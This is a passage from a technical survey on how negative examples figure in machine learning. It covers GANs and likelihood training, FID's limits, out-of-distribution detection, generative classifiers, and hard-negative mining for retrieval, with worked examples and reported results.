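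GANs have since closed much of the gap with diffusion models. Hyun and colleagues' CAT needs only one network run per image, and its FID is not much worse than that of diffusion models that need hundreds. But other methods can now also produce good images in a single run, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 for one of them. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) concludes that GANs are no longer at the frontier and remain useful mainly for their speed and the fine control they give over the image.

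The result for text was more one-sided. Text GANs are harder to train because choosing a word is a discrete step, and the discriminator's gradient cannot pass through it. Several groups nevertheless reported that their GANs beat likelihood-trained language models. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (first posted in 2018), Caccia and colleagues objected that these comparisons measured the quality of the text and mostly ignored its variety. Lowering a language model's temperature makes it choose its most probable words more often, which improves quality but reduces variety. When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of both kinds of model, the likelihood-trained ones produced more varied text at equal quality. Developers still pretrain large language models by likelihood.

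### How maximum likelihood supplies its own negatives

It would be too quick to conclude from this record that negatives are unnecessary. Some likelihood-trained models, called *energy-based models*, give each example a score f(x) and convert the scores to probabilities:

q(x) = exp(f(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(f(x)) over all possible examples. The log probability of a real example is f(x) − log Z, so training has to raise the example's score and lower log Z. The gradient of log Z turns out to be the average gradient of the score over examples drawn from the model itself. The gradient of the average log likelihood is therefore

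(average of ∇f over real examples) − (average of ∇f over the model's own samples).

Maximum likelihood training raises the scores of real examples and lowers the scores of whatever the model currently generates, much as GAN training does with a discriminator's scores. Suppose 80% of real images show cats and 20% show dogs, while the model generates equal numbers of each. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the cat score and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for the dog score. Training lowers the dog score, although some real images show dogs, because the model generates too many of them. The scores stop changing when the model's proportions match those in the data.

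Something similar happens in an ordinary language model, which scores every possible next word and normalises the scores into probabilities. Each time training raises the score of the word that came next, it lowers the score of every other word in proportion to the probability the model had given it. Training on positives alone avoids the work of collecting negatives, but in such models the objective still lowers the scores of the model's own guesses.

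### A likelihood model as its own discriminator

Zheng and colleagues based a training method called Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) on this overlap. It starts with two copies of a generator that has finished its likelihood training. One copy stays frozen and produces the fakes, while the other keeps learning. The frozen copy assigns an example x the probability r(x), and the learning copy assigns it q(x).

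A GAN would now need a separate discriminator. The best one for telling real examples from the frozen copy's fakes is p(x)/(p(x) + r(x)), by the formula from Goodfellow and colleagues. DDO puts the learning copy in place of the unknown p:

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + r(x)) = σ(log(q(x)/r(x))),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is the usual one for a discriminator:

L = −(average of log D(x) over real examples) − (average of log(1 − D(x)) over fakes).

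If the model is flexible enough, D reaches its best possible value only when q equals p. A perfect discriminator would then also be a perfect generator. This setup is noise-contrastive estimation with the frozen copy as the noise.

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = Σ (1 − D(x)) · (q(x) − p(x)) · ∇log q(x),

summed over all possible x (an integral for images). Following it downhill raises q where the model gives too little probability and lowers it where the model gives too much. Without the factor 1 − D(x), it would be exactly the gradient of maximum likelihood. At the start of training the two copies are identical and D(x) is 0.5 everywhere, so the first step is on average just half an ordinary likelihood step. The methods diverge only as the copies do. The factor then gives more weight to examples whose probability the learning copy has reduced, and less to those whose probability it has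 raised.

In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues estimate log(q/r) from how accurately each copy removes noise from the image, rather than computing it exactly, because computing an image's likelihood under a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. They also multiply the log ratio by a small number β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, because the log likelihoods can run into the thousands, which would push σ to 0 or 1 and leave almost no gradient. Finally, they give the fakes a separate weight α.

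This changes the answer that training aims for. According to their Theorem 3.3, for a suitable α the best model is no longer p but is proportional to

p(x)^(1/β) · r(x)^(1 − 1/β).

Suppose the real data are half cats and half dogs, and the frozen copy draws 60% cats. With β = 1, the best model draws 50% cats, which matches the data. With β = 0.5, it draws 40% cats, as far below the correct share as the frozen copy was above it. With β = 0.1, it draws about 2.5% cats. If training ran to the end with a typical β, the model would draw far too few cats, a much larger error than the frozen copy's mild excess.

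For this reason, Zheng and colleagues stop each round early, after less than 1% of the original amount of training, and use the improved model as the frozen copy in the next round. They improved two diffusion models this way, EDM on CIFAR-10 and its successor EDM2 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 1.79 to 1.30 after 16 rounds. On ImageNet, it fell from 1.58 to 0.97 at 64 by 64 pixels after 24 rounds, and from 1.96 to 1.26 at 512 by 512 after 28.

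More likelihood training did not help in a test on CIFAR-10, so the improvement does seem to depend on the new objective. It also depended on a search. In each round, about 20 machines tried different values of α and β, and the researchers checked FID throughout and kept the model with the lowest score. Choosing the best of many runs would make any method look better, though it probably can't explain a fall in FID as large as 40%. The more serious problem is that the objective's target lies beyond the real distribution and the researchers used FID to decide when to stop, so a low final FID is weak evidence that the model has come closer to the data in any other respect.

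### Whether a lower FID means a better match

FID compares only the means and covariances of features from one network. *What FID Hides* (2026) shows that unrecognisable images can therefore score better than real photographs. The experiment starts from 512 images of random noise and adjusts their pixels until the feature means and covariances match those of ImageNet photographs. The adjusted images reach an FID of 24.7, while a second set of real photographs scores 58.6. Both scores are high because the sets are small.

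Less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that real ImageNet photographs held out from training have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, where lower is better. Many recent generators score lower, including the larger DDO model, which scores 1.26 when its images are reduced to the same size. Yang and colleagues then trained a generator directly to lower its FID and reached 0.72. Yet people asked to choose between real photographs and the output of their strongest generator chose the photographs more often.

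They also built a broader measure that averages the same kind of distance over six networks, scaled so that the held-out photographs score 1. In one run, training on FID improved a generator's FID from 3.31 to 1.22 but worsened its score on the broader measure from 13.70 to 17.67. That run used badly outdated statistics about the generator's output, and better settings improved both measures. Even so, the generator with the lowest FID did not produce the best-looking images. Training on features from SigLIP, a newer network, raised FID to 7.71 but lowered the broader measure to 5.85 and visibly improved object shapes.

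FID can also get worse as individual images get better. When the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes more denoising steps, its images score higher on a model of human preferences, but their FID against COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, rises. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) split the FID into contributions from different directions in feature space. Two thirds of the increase came from one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. With more steps, the generator's images moved further towards the simple pictures.

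In this case FID arguably worked as intended. COCO is full of cluttered scenes, so a generator that avoids them has moved away from the real distribution, however attractive its pictures are. FID can detect some differences between distributions that nobody would see in a single image, such as the missing people outside the churches, but a low FID doesn't rule out other differences. For DDO, Zheng and colleagues report FID on every dataset and the Inception score on one, and the samples they print look better. A real improvement is therefore likely, but these results don't show whether the model now covers rare kinds of image any better.

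### Adversarial fine-tuning with other measures

Lin and colleagues come closer to answering that question, with a method that keeps a separate discriminator. They start with generators already trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise to a real image. The usual loss is the squared error of the predicted direction. They argue that squared error is a poor guide to which of the network's unavoidable errors spoil an image. They replace this loss with a discriminator that learns alongside the generator to tell real directions from predicted ones.

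They tested this on two generators, SiT and JiT, without guidance. They report FID, precision (roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and recall (roughly the share of real images that the generator's output covers).

| Generator and further training | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, none | 8.26 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SiT, 10 more epochs of the usual loss | 8.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
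| SiT, 10 epochs of adversarial training | 3.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| JiT, none | 7.17 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| JiT, 10 more epochs of the usual loss | 9.30 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| JiT, 10 epochs of adversarial training | 3.57 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The adversarial training improved SiT's sample quality without reducing its coverage. JiT's precision rose and its recall fell slightly, a mild form of the usual GAN pattern of higher quality but lower coverage. Guidance provides much of the same benefit. With the best guidance setting for each version, adversarial training still improves SiT's FID from 2.06 to 1.53, but JiT's only from 1.86 to 1.80.

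A larger text-to-image model was also evaluated without FID, using GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects, colours, numbers and positions specified in the prompt. With guidance, the model scored 0.85 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 0.81 for a version given the same amount of ordinary training. Without guidance, the scores were 0.71 and 0.60. Lin and colleagues warn that the generated images aren't guaranteed to match the true distribution, especially for rare kinds of image. Training is also sensitive to how often the discriminator is updated. For SiT, they used 16 discriminator updates per generator update, and when they tried 8, training collapsed and FID rose to 295.

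*Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies DDO to text, using it to speed up language models that fill in many words at once over a series of steps. A student model learns to produce in a few steps what a slower teacher produces in many, and it solves mathematics and coding problems more accurately than earlier fast versions. The "real" examples are the teacher's answers and the fakes come from a copy of the student, so the labels again indicate where an answer came from, not whether it is correct.

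## Likelihood-trained models used to recognise, without negatives

A likelihood-trained model, trained only on real examples, can also be used to recognise a concept, which makes it a control for the adversarial methods. If it recognises the intended concept well, negatives may be unnecessary.

The simplest approach is to compute p(x), the probability the model gives to a new example, and reject the example if p(x) falls below a threshold. Alternatively, we can learn a distribution p(x | class) for each class and find the most probable class by Bayes' rule:

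p(class | x) = p(x | class) · p(class) / p(x).

A model used in this second way is a *generative classifier*. An ordinary classifier learns p(class | x) directly.

Suppose a model has learned from equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and we set the threshold for p(x) at 0.0001.

| New picture | p(x given cat) | p(x given dog) | p(x) | p(cat given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.75 |
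| A truck | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.75 |

Thresholding accepts the cat and rejects the truck. The generative classifier labels both as cats because it only compares the two classes. But that comparison also cancels out whatever the classes share. If a plain background makes a picture ten times as probable under both classes, p(x) rises tenfold while p(cat | x) stays at 0.75.

Only thresholding the likelihood is a strict control, because it needs no wrong answers. A generative classifier for recognising correct answers would still need wrong answers to learn the other class, although training would never require it to tell the two classes apart.

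### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

Thresholding the likelihood can fail badly on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. Glow needed 3.46 bits per colour value to describe new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for SVHN images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the house numbers got a higher likelihood than the kind of image Glow was trained on. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

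Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. A model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothes. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, so a policy rewarded for p(x) could score very well by producing blank images.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to how much the pixels vary. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance. Suppose we fit a bell curve to data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The part of the log density that depends on x is −x²/8, which averages −0.5 on that data. On data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, it averages −0.125, so the narrower data gets a higher likelihood than the data we fitted the curve to.

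More generally, simpler images get higher likelihoods. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compressed images with standard compressors such as PNG and compared the file sizes with the likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was below −0.9. They suggest that file size alone would detect outliers almost as well as the likelihood does, even though it doesn't depend on the training set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, give a compatible explanation, which is that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and those relations are not specific to the training images.

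The Glow model never generates anything like a house number, even though it gives house numbers high likelihood. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), explains this with the idea of a *typical set*, the region where nearly all of a distribution's samples fall. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost every sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55 units away, because the much larger volume at that distance outweighs the higher density near the centre.

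They therefore proposed rejecting a batch of images if its average likelihood is either much lower or much higher than that of the training data. With the CIFAR-10 model, this test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. The test can't work when the likelihoods coincide, though, and a Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same range of likelihoods as faces.

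Researchers disagree about whether the models are also badly fitted. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that they probably are, and gives an example in which the best-fitting bell curve peaks at a value highly atypical of the data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) finds that a generalised typical-set test works well on the usual benchmarks, and concludes that the failure of thresholding doesn't by itself prove a bad fit.

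A better fit might not be enough. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) credits Le Lan and Dinh with showing that thresholding density can fail even with a perfect model, because density depends on how we represent the data. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has a density of 1. If we record x² instead, the same data have a density of 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. A threshold of 1 would now reject the second value, although it is exactly as common as before.

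### Repairs that need few or no outliers

The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of representation multiplies both by the same factor. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second model on copies of the training data in which they had randomly altered some of the pixels, typically 10% to 20%. The alterations destroy shapes but preserve general properties, such as how much of the picture is black. Their score is

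log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the second model. Whatever both models capture equally well cancels out.

The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random example of the right kind. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing images, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. On a harder task, detecting DNA from bacteria discovered after the training data were collected, it raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. Serrà and colleagues' correction is also a ratio, with a compression program as the second model, and it raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

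Ren and colleagues also used the altered images as negatives. A classifier trained to separate clothing pictures from altered copies had an AUROC of 0.455 on digits, slightly worse than chance. They suggest that it had learned features that reveal the alterations but are of little use for detecting other outliers. The altered images did help a classifier trained to name the type of clothing. Adding them as an extra class raised its AUROC from 0.734 to 0.877, still well below the ratio's 0.994. The ratio method also partly depended on outliers, because Ren and colleagues used a separate set of them to choose its settings.

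Another fix is to model features instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a modern diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They then trained diffusion models on the features that pretrained networks extract from ImageNet photographs, and tested them on four sets of outliers. The average AUROC was 0.932 with features from DINOv2 but only 0.638 with features from MAE, both of which are networks trained without labels. A simple method that measures the distance to nearby training examples scored 0.931 on the DINOv2 features, so the choice of features mattered far more than the use of a likelihood model.

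Thresholding also works on many ordinary tabular datasets. Kim and colleagues tried it with a simple flow on 47 of them, and its mean AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of the 14 methods they compared. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. For images, researchers are still proposing new scores in response to the paradox, including the one in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

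### Outlier exposure

We could also show the model some negatives instead of correcting its score. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with ordinary web images that were not designed to fool a model. They fine-tuned a density model of CIFAR-10 until it gave each real training image a higher likelihood than the outliers by a fixed margin, then tested it on other kinds of outlier. Its AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758, and its average over eight kinds of outlier rose from 0.658 to 0.837. The improvement is large, but the result on house numbers is still below what Ren and colleagues achieved with a ratio.

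Outlier exposure also works for ordinary classifiers, which can flag an image as an outlier when they give no class a high probability. The fine-tuning trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that trains the classifier alongside a GAN, whose images are meant to lie near the boundaries between classes.

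| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.881 | 0.672 |
| GAN images as outliers | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| GAN images, then real outliers | 0.972 | 0.779 |

The GAN images helped a little and the real ones helped much more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GAN method, because its inventors had tuned it separately for each kind of test outlier, while Hendrycks and colleagues used its default settings throughout. They also made outliers by adding noise to images, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

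Variety mattered here, as it did for the generated images that Dai and colleagues used. Detection improved markedly when the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier came from 30 classes of CIFAR-100 instead of ten, but further classes added very little. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers, a form of hard-negative mining, improved detection of the hardest test cases but slightly worsened detection of plain noise. In the text experiments, the outliers were too easy to separate by superficial cues, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to edit them to look more like the training text.

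### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

Comparing classes has worked much better than thresholding. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests class comparison on five datasets in which an easy cue usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water. The paper compares diffusion models for images and a small language model for text with ordinary classifiers and with three methods designed to reduce reliance on such cues. The harder test in the table measures accuracy on the group of examples where a method does worst, on data from a new source, or both at once.

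| Task (dataset) | Usual test: ordinary, % | Usual test: generative, % | Harder test: ordinary, % | Harder test: best of three remedies, % | Harder test: generative, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird (Waterbirds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tumour in tissue (Camelyon) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
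| Land use from satellite (FMoW) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comment (CivilComments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five harder tests, though only narrowly on CelebA. But it lost almost 11 points on the usual test for toxic comments. Every network was trained from scratch, so we can't tell from these results how the generative classifier would compare with the pretrained classifiers people normally use.

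Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training objectives. Once an ordinary classifier can label most examples by the background, its loss on them is close to zero and it learns very little more from them. (Contrastive learning has a related problem, known as feature suppression.) A generative model has to account for the whole input, including the bird, so it keeps learning from every example. Measurements on the toxic-comment task fit this explanation. The ordinary classifier's gradient on typical examples soon vanished, while the generative model's grew slightly.

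They also tested whether the benefit came from better features learned by modelling the text. They trained the same language model to predict each comment and then its label, so that it learned both p(x) and p(class | x). On the harder test this version scored 35.4%, about the same as a version that predicted only the label (35.7%). The version that predicted the comment from the label scored 61.4%. The benefit therefore came from comparing how probable the input is under each class, not from better features.

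A generative classifier learns about both the cue and the concept, but gives more weight to whichever predicts the class more reliably. Suppose 99% of positives and 1% of negatives have the intended concept, while 90% of positives and 10% of negatives have the cue. Suppose also that the two features are independent within each class and that the classes are equally common. An input with the cue but not the concept has probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the positive class and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 under the negative class, so the classifier gives it an 8% chance of being positive. An input with the concept but not the cue gets 92%, so the classifier gets both inputs right without added counterexamples.

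But the calculation relies on the one example in ten where the cue is misleading. If the cue were as reliable as the concept, both inputs would get 50%. If every expert answer had the same layout and a few were wrong, the cue could be more reliable than the concept, and the classifier would follow the cue. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation with one intended and one misleading feature. When the intended feature was very consistent, a simple generative classifier almost ignored the misleading one after 16 examples, whereas an ordinary classifier needed thousands. When they made the intended feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse on both kinds of test.

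Having to account for the whole input can also be a weakness. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, has the model predict that noise once for each candidate class, and picks the class with the smallest error. Because the error is summed over all the pixels, a large background can outweigh a small object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that one such classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.8% when the background's colour changed and to 72.4% when its texture changed. With the background removed, the classifier reached only 81.3%, compared with 97.1% for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The background would cancel out if it were equally probable under every class, but it may not be, because a word like "boat" also makes water more probable.

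*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) found that diffusion classifiers can recognise where objects are in a picture but not how many there are.

They are also slow. With 1,000 classes and 50 noise samples for each, classifying one image takes 50,000 network runs, where an ordinary classifier needs one. *BiGain* (2026) describes reducing this number by scoring every class roughly, discarding the worst, and using the remaining runs on the rest. A language model needs only one run per class, so speed is much less of an obstacle for text.

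## Hard-negative mining for search and matching

For any given question, a search engine has to reject nearly everything in its collection. MS MARCO, a standard collection for training search models, contains 8.8 million passages, and its annotators marked an average of 1.1 as relevant to each question. Using all the others as negatives would take too much computation, so many researchers use the wrong passages that the model currently ranks highest. These hard negatives come from the learner's current mistakes, as an opponent's examples do, but researchers select them from existing passages instead of having an opponent write them.

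### How a retriever learns from one query

A *dense retriever* turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, and their dot product is the score s(q, d). In training, a softmax converts the scores of one relevant document d⁺ and several negatives d⁻ into probabilities. The loss is

L = −log [ exp s(q, d⁺) / (exp s(q, d⁺) + Σ exp s(q, d⁻)) ].

The gradient with respect to a negative's score is that negative's softmax probability, so training hardly changes the score of a negative that already has a low probability.

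Take the query "how many kilohertz in a megahertz", and suppose the relevant passage scores 8.

| Negatives | Their scores | Their probabilities | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random passages | 1, 0, −1 | 0.00091, 0.00034, 0.00012 | 0.00137 |
| Three top-ranked passages on related topics | 7.5, 7, 6.5 | 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | 0.545 |

The top-ranked passages give a gradient about 400 times larger than random ones do. The retriever has almost nothing left to learn from random passages, even if it would still rank some wrong passages too high in a real search.

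In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens by comparing the negatives used in training with the 100 wrong passages the retriever ranked highest for each query. Random negatives had no overlap with these passages, and negatives from BM25, a traditional keyword-matching method, had 15%. Their method, ANCE, searches the whole collection with a recent copy of the retriever and draws negatives from the top 200 results. Its overlap started at 63% and rose towards 100%.

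Each retriever's score is its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if the top ten contain none. On MS MARCO, random negatives gave 0.261, BM25 negatives 0.299 and ANCE 0.330. Choosing the hardest passages within each small training batch gave only 0.256, because a batch rarely contains a passage that is hard for a given query.

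Xiong and colleagues attributed the benefit to faster learning. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*, argue instead that random and hard negatives train the retriever for different goals. They count an error each time an irrelevant passage ranks above a relevant one. Training on random negatives minimises the total number of errors, which a few queries can dominate. For one retriever trained this way, 0.2% of queries produced 60% of the errors. Training on hard negatives minimises only the errors near the top, where people look. Consistent with this, the retriever trained on random negatives made fewer errors overall than one trained mainly on hard negatives, averaging 659 per query against 1,128, but more within the top 200, 39.3 against 35.8.

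Hard negatives also go out of date, because training lowers their scores and the retriever starts ranking other wrong passages at the top. When Zhan and colleagues refreshed the negatives only every 5,000 steps, performance fluctuated and was usually worse than with random negatives. Adding random negatives helped, and so did searching again at every step while keeping the document representations fixed. Together these changes raised MRR to 0.347, compared with 0.338 for ANCE and 0.301 for random negatives alone in the same tests.

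Mining doesn't always help. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a multilingual system for finding scientific sources. The system had its best English recall when it used just other queries' documents as negatives, though one type of mined negative gave the best average recall across languages.

### Hard negatives as an estimate of the full gradient

If computation were free, the softmax could include every document in the collection. Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, treat the usual loss as an approximation to this full cross-entropy loss and ask how the choice of negatives affects the error. (Noise-contrastive estimation here means training on a correct label and a few sampled wrong ones.)

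Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to label y when the softmax covers all labels. Write γ(y|x) for the probability that y enters the small sample and that a draw from the sample's softmax then picks it. By their Theorem 3.1, the gradient of the full loss minus that of the sampled loss, for a parameter θᵢ, is the average over inputs x of

Σ (p(y|x) − γ(y|x)) · ∂s(x, y)/∂θᵢ,

where the sum runs over all labels y. This difference is the bias, and it vanishes when γ equals p.

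Suppose there are 1,000 labels. The correct one and one wrong one have equal scores, and the rest score so low that they hardly matter. The full softmax gives the confusing wrong label a probability of 0.5. With one random negative per query, that label is sampled about once in 999 queries and then gets half the probability, so γ is about 0.0005 and training almost entirely misses the most important correction. If we instead draw the negative in proportion to the model's probabilities, the confusing label comes up almost every time and γ is about 0.5.

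Zhang and Stratos tested this on artificial data with 1,000 labels and four negatives per update. Random negatives made the task trivial, so the loss soon fell almost to zero while the gradient stayed biased. With hard negatives, the loss closely tracked the full loss, and the gradient's bias disappeared as the model improved.

Their Theorem 3.2 states that the bias is zero if we draw the negatives independently from the model and the model's probabilities are already correct. This is true when each input has only one correct label, but not in general. Suppose label A is right for 80% of identical inputs and B for 20%, and the model has learned exactly that, so the full gradient is zero. With one negative per input, 16% of draws pair a positive A with a negative B, which pushes A's score up by 0.2. Another 16% pair a positive B with a negative A, which pushes A's score down by 0.8. On average,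 training pushes A's score down by 0.096, although the score was already right. This problem could have been hard to see in the artificial data because the probabilities there were sharply peaked. It could matter more in a search engine, where many documents may answer the same query.

Theorem 3.3 connects mining to adversarial training. For a fixed model, choosing the highest-scoring wrong labels as negatives maximises the loss, because the loss rises with every negative's score. Mining the top wrong results is therefore the same choice a loss-maximising adversary would make. The theorem doesn't prove that training against such an adversary is a good idea. This adversary is also weaker than a GAN's generator, because it can only choose from existing labels.

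In practice, hard negatives helped. Zhang and Stratos tested them on entity linking, which means matching a mention in a text to a description of the thing it refers to. The test used fictional worlds that were absent from training. Their best system reached 67.1% accuracy, 4.1 points above the previous record. Hard negatives can't account for all of this gain, since the earlier system had already used some and the new one also had a more elaborate retriever. Their effect is clearer when the retriever stays the same and the measure is how often the correct entity is among its top 64 results. With a simple retriever, replacing random negatives with hard ones raised this rate from 81.8% to 84.9%. With the elaborate one, hard negatives raised it from 87.6% to 88.7%, and an equal mixture of hard and random negatives raised it to 89.6%.

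Hard negatives also seem to have moved the retriever closer to the intended concept. Mentions that share few words with the correct entity's title were the category that improved most often. One passage described the "destruction" of the city of Mournhold, and the correct entity was an event, the Sack of Mournhold. The retriever trained on random negatives returned people, devices and institutions whose descriptions shared names with the passage, while the one trained on hard negatives found the event. Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching words is enough to reject random negatives but not hard ones. Shared words correspond to the cue in the two-feature example, and mining finds negatives that have the cue without the concept.

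### When the top-ranked negatives are relevant

Nobody can read 8.8 million passages for each query, so researchers usually treat unlabelled passages as irrelevant. This assumption is safe for random passages but much less safe for those a good retriever ranks highest.

In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and found that about 70% were relevant. For the megahertz question, the second-ranked "negative" explained that kilo means a thousand and mega a million. If we add such a passage to the earlier example with a score of 9, it gets a softmax probability of 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the three true negatives combined, so training would push the correct answer's score down harder than any true negative's.

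Adding unfiltered hard negatives reduced the retriever's MRR from 0.333 to 0.260. ANCE's negatives helped even though they were also unfiltered, possibly because drawing from the top 200 results includes more passages that really are irrelevant. The test labels are incomplete too, so test scores may understate how well new kinds of retriever perform. In one passage-ranking test, Xiong and colleagues found that 14.8% of ANCE's top ten results had never been judged, compared with 5.9% of BM25's.

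Face recognition ran into a similar problem earlier. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to place photographs of the same person close together. Each training example had an anchor photograph, another of the same person and one of somebody else. If D⁺ and D⁻ are the squared distances from the anchor to the matching and the non-matching photograph, the loss is

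max(0, D⁺ − D⁻ + 0.2).

If Schroff and colleagues had searched the whole training set for the nearest non-matching photographs, mislabelled and poor-quality images would have dominated the results. Even within a batch, the hardest negatives sometimes made the network collapse early in training, so that it placed every face at the same point. The researchers avoided this by using *semi-hard* negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the matching photograph is, but by less than the margin of 0.2.

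If D⁺ is 0.5, a negative at 0.4 is too hard and has a loss of 0.3, one at 0.6 is semi-hard and has a loss of 0.1, and one at 0.9 is too easy and has a loss of 0. A collapsed network has a loss of 0.2 on every example, because all its distances are zero. Collapse therefore reduces the loss on the hardest negative but increases it on the semi-hard one, which helps explain why the rule works. The rule should also exclude many mislabelled photographs of the same person, since these tend to be very close to the anchor. However, it also excludes real lookalikes, which the network gets most wrong.

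The hardest negatives aren't always harmful. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) notes that many researchers have used them successfully and that FaceNet's collapses occurred with batches of thousands of images.

Qu and colleagues still used hard negatives but filtered them with a second model, a *cross-encoder*. It reads the query and the passage together, which makes it more accurate than a retriever but too slow to search millions of passages. They kept a top-ranked passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With this filter, the mining procedure that had been harmful raised MRR to 0.364.

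### Relabelling with language models

Later researchers have used language models for the checking. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to search the hard negatives of seven training datasets for relevant passages, and the stronger GPT-4o to recheck the queries it flagged. By their count, 326,301 of MS MARCO's 485,823 training examples (67%) contained at least one false negative, although their text gives the share as 56%. In a dataset of scientific papers, the share was about 3%.

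They compared several ways of handling these passages, using two retrievers of different sizes. The table gives nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. BEIR is a collection of search tasks, and seven of the 16 used here came from datasets absent from training.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5, all 16 | E5, unseen 7 | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen 7 |
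|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as negatives | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Discard the whole training example | 0.506 | 0.423 | not reported | not reported |
| Remove only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Removing the false negatives helped E5 slightly and didn't help Qwen2.5-7B. Relabelling them as positives helped both, and E5 gained most on the unseen datasets. This fits the two-feature example, where only new positives can widen a concept the learner has drawn too narrowly. A passage the annotators missed may well express the answer differently from the one they found.

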